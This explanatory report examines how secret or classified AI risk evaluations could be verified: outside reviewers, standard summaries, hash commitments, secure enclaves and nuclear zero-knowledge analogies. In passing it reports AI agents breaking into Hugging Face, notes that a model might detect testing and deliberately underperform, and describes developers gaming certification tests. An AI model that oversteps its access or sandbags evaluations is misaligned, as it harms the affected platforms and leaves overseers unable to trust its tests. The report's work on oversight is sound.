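Some evidence can't be made public but can be shown to an external reviewer, a person or body outside the developer who publishes a judgment on it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed such evidence several times. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, to investigate. The two groups reconstructed the attack from about 1,300 records of the agents' activity and published their account on the same day as OpenAI's own. Protect Democracy cited this in its lawsuit as an example of the openness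 it wanted from the government.

METR also reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on whether Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, could cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had concluded that the risk was very low. The published report omits some material, including an appendix that appears in the table of contents only as "[Appendix redacted]".

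METR told readers that Anthropic had given it additional non-public material and that it had also used some non-public information from an earlier review. It described the process in an appendix. It then assessed Anthropic's argument and conclusion separately.

METR found the argument inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model, but METR thought the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and it thought Anthropic had overlooked the danger of a model that greatly speeds up AI research before it can do all of that research itself.

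METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field of research. Readers can therefore see that METR's agreement doesn't depend only on documents Anthropic chose to share.

METR published two versions of its review because it expected Anthropic to revise the report in response. The first covers the report as METR received it, and the second covers the changes METR expected. METR recommended that readers use the first. Without it, they might have seen only the corrected report and a favorable review.

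Even a good reviewer can miss a problem that the company has missed. In August, Anthropic disclosed that its filters against biological weapons had not run on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and affected about 50,000 people. Anthropic found no clearly concerning misuse. But it had not considered these platforms as a source of risk in the February report, so it changed its assessment of the risk for that period from "very low" to "low". METR had reviewed a different section. To find the gap, a reviewer of the biology section would have had to ask about a system that the report didn't mention.

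### Redaction and review in the August report

The rules behind Anthropic's August 2026 risk report don't guarantee an external review, but they let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that chooses members of Anthropic's board, request one. The trust had not done so when Anthropic published the report on 14 August. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) argued that the trust should at least request one next time. Mowshowitz was impressed by how much the company had disclosed, but only "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it", a presumption that an external reviewer could test.

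Anthropic had a copy of Claude Mythos 5 review the report. It gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, left out or unnecessarily redacted what the company knew. Claude took 24 minutes and called the report largely faithful. It also criticised Anthropic for redacting the whole account of one incident that was among the most informative about the model's behaviour, when the company could have published a version without the sensitive details. The Next Web reported that Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them with the report.

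This check is better than none because it tells readers that a significant incident is missing and that a partial account was possible. But a Claude model was assessing a report about Claude models, as noted in its review, and Anthropic controlled both the model and the files. An outside reviewer who had read about the incident could tell the public whether it changed the overall risk, without describing what happened.

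### When the missing material is classified

Anthropic redacts material to protect its own secrets, so it can show the redacted material to anyone it trusts. Classified results belong to the government, and Anthropic can't show reviewers results that it isn't allowed to see.

| | Company secret | Classified result |
|---|---|---|
| Who can admit a reviewer | The company | The agency, if the reviewer has a clearance and a need to know |
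| Usual condition | A confidentiality agreement | A clearance and a lifelong duty of secrecy |
| Who checks the review before publication | The company, if the agreement provides for it | Government officials |
| Penalty for revealing the secret | Usually a lawsuit | Possibly prison |
| Who can end the access | The company | The government |

The last row matters for reviewers' independence. A company that shuts out a critical reviewer may look as if it has something to hide, and the reviewer can say publicly what happened. An agency, however, can decide that a reviewer no longer needs to know, and may not have to explain why. A reviewer whose living depends on a clearance therefore has a reason to soften any criticism of the agency that controls their access.

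A cleared reviewer could still publish some of the kinds of findings METR published. For example, they could write that the testers counted a missing answer as a failure, or that the conclusion is broader than the evidence. An attacker would learn nothing about weapons from either statement. The reviewer could also report whether the secret material had changed their mind, though not always why. But an official would have to approve each sentence, and readers couldn't tell whether a mild review had been harsher before approval.

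### What state laws add

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with nuclear weapons. But the requirement covers assessments that a developer carries out under its own published framework, and it isn't clear whether a test that NNSA runs would count. Anthropic wrote in February that it addresses SB 53 in documents separate from its risk reports.

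Developers may redact their publications to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years.

These rules would improve on Anthropic's five sentences about NNSA only if the missing results counted as a redaction. A redaction removes something from a document, and Anthropic may never have written the results into one. The duty to keep the full version doesn't help much either, because Anthropic never received the questions, answers or marks, and could keep at most the metrics.

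SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. A company that accurately repeated a mistaken government conclusion would probably not be breaking the law.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's SB 53 closely, so the same difficulties are likely to arise in New York. Neither law requires an independent audit. California's legislators dropped a proposed audit requirement from SB 53 before passing it.

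Illinois went further with SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028. Illinois can require a company to show an auditor its files, but it can't give the auditor a federal clearance or make NNSA share its results. For a classified nuclear test, the auditor could see at most what the company's uncleared staff see.

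An audit could still fill some of the gaps in the system cards. An auditor could look up when the metrics arrived, which version of the model they covered, who read them, and whether the company released the model before or after receiving them.

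## Ways to verify secret results without publishing them

State auditors can't see NNSA's results, but the government could make secret results easier to check without releasing them. It could show the evidence to outside experts with clearances or publish a fuller summary. It could also publish a digital fingerprint of the evidence, so that any later change could be detected. Another option is to run tests on hardware that hides the questions from the developer and the model from the tester.

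| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open | Who the public must still trust | Use on AI tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared outside assessors | Other experts have seen the evidence and agree | Whether they share the agency's mistakes | The assessors and whoever pays them | Proposed in October 2026 |
| Standard summary | What exactly the agency claims | Whether the claims are true | The agency | Unclassified tests only, as far as is known |
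| Published fingerprint (hash) | Nobody changed the questions, scoring rule or results later | Whether the test was any good | Whoever checks the match | Secret software flaws found by an AI model |
| Private computation | A particular program ran on a particular model and questions | Whether the questions and marking were good | The chip maker, the cloud company and whoever reviewed the code | Pilots in 2024 and 2026 |

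### Outside assessors with clearances

The Federation of American Scientists wants outside experts to check the NSA's work under Executive Order 14409. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centers as assessors. Contractors such as universities and nonprofit companies run these centers. Center staff with security clearances would assess a model, and the agencies would then make the final decision on whether it was above the threshold.

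The Federation names four candidates that already work on AI and cyber security: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.

The plan borrows from FedRAMP, the programme through which the government approves commercial cloud services. An independent assessor tests each service and officials decide whether to authorise it, but the cloud company usually pays the assessor. AI developers couldn't pay the research centres this way, because the centres' agreements with their sponsors restrict outside work. The Federation concludes that the centres would have no stake in the result. MITRE (2025) makes a similar claim about its own centres, which by law can't manufacture products or compete with industry. Those centres do work with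 companies, for example through joint research and technology licensing.

The centres' ties to the government are a bigger worry. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026), they depend on federal support and must have a long-term strategic relationship with the agency that sponsors them. All four candidates work for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and the NSA directly sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses' centre. GAO's *Defense Research Centers*, which covers all four, reports that the department awards their contracts without competition, that sponsors measure their performance every year, and that the department could oversee them better. A centre that found a serious flaw in the NSA's benchmark would be criticising part of the department that evaluates it.

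An assessor with a different sponsor would have less to lose. For example, the Energy Department's weapons laboratories, which are also federally funded centres, could review the NSA's cyber tests.

The Federation accepts that an assessor would add time and cost, but considers this manageable because the centres already have contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. Time may be the harder problem, because the order's review lasts at most 30 days and an assessor who had to wait for the NSA to finish might get only a few of them.

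If an outside assessor agreed with the NSA, the public would get a second short verdict, which would be most useful if the assessor had written its own questions. The government would have to promise beforehand to announce the assessor's conclusion whatever it was, or the public would hear only about agreement. An assessor could also judge the evidence and the conclusion separately, as METR did after reading material that Anthropic had redacted. No outside assessor is publicly known to have reviewed a classified AI test.

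### A standard public summary

An agency could also itself tell the public more by publishing a form with the same fields for every test. The form below, filled in for an invented test, includes most of the facts that a phrase like "no significant concern" leaves out.

| Field | Entry | Might it have to stay secret? |
|---|---|---|
| Tester | Five assessors at a national laboratory | No |
| Dates | 2 to 20 March | No |
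| Model version | Model A, the version that went on sale on 1 April | No |
| Safeguards | Refusals and filters switched off | Rarely |
| Subject | Whether the model helps physicists without weapons experience solve weapons design problems | The problems themselves, yes |
| Number of trials | 160 attempts, 80 of them with the model | No |
| Comparison group | Physicists with similar training who had only a search engine | No |
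| Threshold, set in advance | Concern if the model doubles the success rate | Possibly |
| Result | Below the threshold | The exact scores, yes |
| Confidence | Moderate: about an 80% chance of detecting a doubling | Possibly |
| Dissent | One assessor of the five disagreed | The reason, possibly |
| Repeat tests | None so far | No |

A classification officer would have to review the entries together, because an outsider could combine them to estimate how hard the secret problems were. For example, if each group made 80 attempts and the test had an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate, about a fifth of the attempts without the model succeeded, assuming the testers used a conventional statistical test. The officer could prevent such an estimate by releasing only the word "moderate".

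The dissent field can be useful even if the reason for the dissent stays secret. A reader who learns that one of five experts disagreed will trust the verdict a little less, and a member of Congress with access will know to ask why.

A summary like this proves nothing by itself, because the agency could fill it in wrongly, but its claims are specific enough for other people to contradict. The developer's staff know which version they delivered and when, and an inspector general could compare every line with the records. CAISI's reports on DeepSeek contain many of these details for unclassified tests. No agency is known to have published such a summary for a classified test.

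### Common Criteria as a precedent

Governments have used a similar mix of public claims and confidential evidence for decades when buying secure computer products. Under the international standard Common Criteria, a laboratory tests a product such as a firewall, and a national body reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. More than thirty countries recognise these certificates. In *SoK*, Patel (2026) used published records and experience in a testing laboratory to study how such evaluations fail.

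The vendor first writes a Security Target, a document specifying which parts of the product the laboratory will examine and what those parts should do. The laboratory tests only those claims, then sends the evidence to the national body in a confidential report. The public gets the Security Target and a shorter certification report. The process can take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

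Buyers therefore learn much more about a certified firewall than the public learns about a classified AI test. Buyers can look up the exact version and settings that the laboratory examined. But people have often trusted the certificates too much.

Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023), in *sec-certs*, analysed tens of thousands of certification documents and noted that researchers keep finding critical flaws in products certified at high levels. One flaw, ROCA, let attackers calculate a device's secret key from its public one. It affected 800,000 Estonian identity cards and at least a billion chips worldwide, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018). A researcher interviewed in The Parallax's *Trying to secure the 21st century ID card (Q&A)* said the certification laboratories had known the structure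 of the keys but overlooked the weakness. Cleared reviewers of an AI test could also overlook a weakness in the material they are given.

Certificates also hide uneven testing. Patel explains that a laboratory can easily test how a device answers incoming connections, because the tester controls the other end. Connections that the device starts itself are harder to test, so laboratories tend to test them less, but the certificate shows the same pass for both. The search for unknown weaknesses is also often shallower than buyers imagine. For many products, testers look up published flaws and then try attacks that someone with limited time and standard equipment could manage. A nuclear verdict could likewise cover several stages of weapon building when the testers had examined only one of them closely. The invented form has no field for how closely each stage was tested, and should include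 one.

Some certifications fail because the laboratory examined only part of the system. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) describes an IBM device for storing banks' secret keys that achieved the highest level under a related standard. The device had a protective mesh, temperature sensors and X-ray detectors, but a flaw in its banking software, which the evaluation did not cover, let an attacker extract the keys without touching the hardware. A verdict on an AI model would have the same gap if testers examined the model alone and the developer then sold it with web access and software tools.

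The vendor also chooses and pays the laboratory, so it has a reason to pick a lenient one. Laboratories can lose their licences for poor work, but Murdoch and colleagues knew of no case where one had. Classified AI tests mostly avoid this problem because a government agency does the testing.

The worst example involved the Ingenico i3300, a device for entering card PINs in shops. Murdoch and colleagues found that a thief could cut a small hole in the case and hook a paperclip onto a line that carried unencrypted PINs. The device was sold as having passed a Common Criteria evaluation. When the researchers asked for the report, they were refused, and they couldn't find out which laboratory had written it. They later learned that a licensed laboratory had done the tests but no government body had reviewed them. The British banks' trade association called the device "evaluated" rather than "certified",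 a distinction few shoppers would notice. *Thinking inside the box*, a presentation of the research, complains that customers had to rely on "a secret report by an undisclosed evaluation laboratory".

Murdoch and colleagues trace the standard back to a 1970 report for the Defense Department about computers that handle classified information. That report didn't discuss publishing results, and they think it didn't need to, because a single agency was responsible for each system and could read the evidence itself. With payment cards, however, banks cited certificates in fraud disputes while often withholding the reports behind them, so customers couldn't get expert help to challenge them. An AI model on public sale is more like a payment card than a military computer, because many of the people at risk can't see the evidence.

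### Fingerprints of secret files

A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one letter of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody has a practical way to make two different files with the same one. An agency could use hashes to commit itself to a secret test:

1. Before the test, the agency puts the questions, scoring rule and pass mark in a file, adds a long random value and publishes the file's hash.
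2. After the test, it does the same with the results.
3. A cleared auditor, or anyone after declassification, gets the files, recalculates the hashes and compares them with the published ones.

If the hashes match, the agency didn't lower the pass mark after seeing the scores or rewrite the results later. The public doesn't learn what is in the files in the meantime.

The random value is necessary because outsiders could otherwise guess short secrets. Suppose the bakery's head baker publishes the hash of the chatbot's score out of ten. A rival can hash all eleven possible scores and see which one matches. Hashing the marks for all ten answers would barely help, since a computer can try all 1,024 patterns almost instantly. If the baker adds a random value of 256 binary digits before hashing, the rival must guess that as well, and there are more than 10<sup>77</sup> possibilities. A long document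 also needs the random value if it follows a standard form in which only the score changes.

Cryptographers call this arrangement a commitment. According to *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026), a commitment must be "hiding", so that the published value leaks nothing about the message, and "binding", so that nobody can later present a different message as the original.

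An agency could commit to each question and its mark separately, with a new random value for each, so that an auditor could open a few without seeing the rest. If 20 of 200 marks are wrong, an auditor who opens 20 at random has an 89% chance of finding at least one error. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) proposes something similar for ordinary AI tests. Reviewers would see small random portions of a live test as images they couldn't copy, and the organisers would publish everything once they retired the test. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) proposes recording commitments on a blockchain, a shared public ledger that is hard to alter. In its pilot study, AI models acting as judges changed some of their scores when the judging was no longer blind.

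Anthropic has used hashes for secret findings from its own tests. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, over 99% of them still unrepaired. Describing the unrepaired flaws would have helped attackers, so the company instead published 15 hashes of reports and working attacks. It promised to release each document within 135 days of telling the affected software's maintainers. This method relies on the difficulty of working backwards from a hash, which is reasonable for a long technical report that nobody could guess, but it would not protect a score or a one-word verdict.

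They also acknowledged the method's main limit in a footnote: a hash proves nothing about a file's contents, and their files "could be empty". A hash also doesn't show whether a test is any good. If the baker asks the chatbot ten questions about cupcakes and commits to every one, the hashes will match, but nobody will know whether the chatbot can make the glaze.

An agency could also mislead people by choosing which files to reveal. It could run a test five times, commit to each result and later show the auditor only the best one. To prevent this, the agency would have to keep a numbered public list of its commitments and account for all of them.

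The public would still have to trust the auditor until the results were declassified. Nuclear results may never be, so the auditor might be the only person outside the agency who ever checks the file against its published hash. Before the agency could publish the hash, a classification officer would also have to accept that it reveals nothing about the secret file. No agency has announced a hash commitment for a classified AI test.

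### Hiding the questions and the model from each other

A hash can show that the files haven't changed, but not that anyone ran the test honestly. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else, can provide some of that evidence. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) used them to show that a model had achieved a stated score while keeping its weights, the numbers that make up the model, private. But the test questions were public, so the paper's method would not keep NNSA's questions secret.

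Luck and colleagues showed that a mathematically sound proof can still mislead. They acted as a dishonest developer who knew the auditor's questions in advance and chose training data to suit them. One of their models scored over 99% on those questions but under 30% on new questions of the same kind. Six of the nine published certification methods they examined were at least partly vulnerable. They propose using test questions that are independent of the model and its training data.

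Secret questions give classified tests some protection from this attack, but repeated testing could weaken that protection. If NNSA gives a developer examples of worrying prompts and the developer trains its next model to refuse similar ones, the model may do better on NNSA's old test than on a new one.

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that both sides of an outside test need secrecy, and that existing methods protect testers particularly badly. Secure hardware can protect both. A secure enclave is an area of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so even the machine's owner can't read it. The chip also signs a hash of the software running in the enclave, using a secret number its manufacturer built in. Outsiders can check the signature to see which software will handle their data.

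*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the first trial with an AI developer, a 2024 pilot by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and Anthropic. The partners tested GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of a public biology dataset, using both as stand-ins for secret material. Agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took only 71 seconds of that time.

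In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a test with real secrets on both sides. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the procedure:

1. The developer and the tester agree on a test, and one of them rents an enclave.
2. Both check the chip's signed hash of the software.
3. The developer sends in the model and the tester sends in the questions, both encrypted.
4. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may black out parts of its own code if software confirms that those parts can't send data out.
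5. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test, sends the results to the agreed recipients and shuts down.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with questions from MLCommons, an industry group that makes AI benchmarks. The questions covered subjects including cyber attacks and chemical, biological and nuclear hazards, and no model had ever processed them. Singapore's AI safety institute tested the same model with its own questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither tester could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the questions or the answers.

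That protection depended partly on trusting Google. An enclave is meant to be safe unless the cloud company and the chip maker work together to break it, but here Google owned both the model and the cloud. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that Google's services also signed and verified the report on the enclave's software. Some of Gemini's code was too hard to rewrite in a form that the testers could inspect, and AVERI accepted this. These weaknesses don't suggest that Google looked at the questions, but a weapons agency would probably want to inspect all the code and have a different company run the enclave.

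Model size is another obstacle. The pilot used a single NVIDIA H100 processor, but the largest models need many processors working together. According to the 2024 account, the timing of messages between those processors could leak information about the model.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) mentions government bodies' tests as a possible use of double-blind evaluations. In March 2026 CAISI agreed to research private testing with OpenMined. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) lists national security among the reasons for keeping test materials confidential. Neither announcement describes a classified test.

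An agency would be very unlikely to send Top Secret questions to a commercial data centre, even encrypted, but it could put an enclave on its own secure network. The developer would then have less reason to fear that officials might copy its model, and the enclave's chip could produce a signed record of the test. Together with published hashes of the model and questions, this record could show the public that a particular program had run on that model and those questions and had put the score in a particular band.

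The record would cover only the work the computer did. In AVERI's test, its own staff decrypted the answers and judged them. Nuclear testers also make up new questions based on a model's answers, and an agency can't commit to those beforehand. Even if the hardware worked perfectly, readers would still have to trust the people who asked the questions and marked the answers.

### What nuclear inspectors can prove

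Arms control inspectors have a similar problem. A country that agrees to dismantle warheads has to show that the ones it hands over are real without revealing how they work. Inspectors could measure each object through an "information barrier", a device that analyses the secret data and displays only whether the object is a real warhead. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out that these barriers make inspections more complex and are hard to certify. The host country must be sure that the device leaks nothing, and the inspectors must be sure that it isn't rigged.

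*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), by the same three researchers, describes how to avoid measuring the secret at all. Inspectors start with a reference warhead that they have good reason to think is real, perhaps one taken from a deployed missile. They then send neutrons through it and through another object to check whether the two match. Detectors behind each object form bubbles when neutrons hit them, and the number of bubbles at each point depends on the material between the detector and the neutron source.

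The pattern of bubbles would reveal the design, so the host secretly loads the detectors beforehand with the opposite pattern. In one of the researchers' simulations, every detector was meant to finish with about 5,000 counts. If the reference warhead would add 1,800 counts at a certain point, the host loads 3,200 there. A matching object brings the total to about 5,000 at every point, so the inspectors see only a uniform result with random variation of around 70 counts. A fake that let through enough neutrons to add 2,400 counts at that point would bring the total there to 5,600, which would stand out clearly.

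A dishonest host could load one set of detectors to suit the reference warhead and another to suit the fake, so the inspectors choose at random which set goes with which object. Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspectors' confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five, because a cheating host would have to be lucky in every round. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, a 2016 paper, demonstrated the technique on real objects without electronic detectors.

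The inspectors' random choice is useful for AI tests too, since an auditor can choose at random which committed questions to open. The rest of the method is harder to transfer because it shows that two objects are the same, which Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) describe as matching against a template. A similar comparison could show that the model on sale is the one the agency tested, but a hash of the model's weights can do that more simply. A classified AI test measures what a model can do, and there is no reference model that everyone agrees is safe. Two safe models could also differ in every weight.

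AI test results can be harder to interpret than the neutron counts used in warhead inspections, because experts may disagree about whether a model's answer would help someone build a bomb. An AI model might also detect that it is being tested and perform below its ability, which a warhead can't do.

Warhead inspections and AI tests also differ in what an honest party may want to keep secret. An honest country wants the inspectors to learn that its warhead is real, and the method lets it reveal only that. An honest AI tester may find that a model is dangerous and want to keep that finding secret until the developer has fixed the problem. A zero-knowledge proof could hide the questions, the answers and the model, but it would still reveal whether the model had passed.
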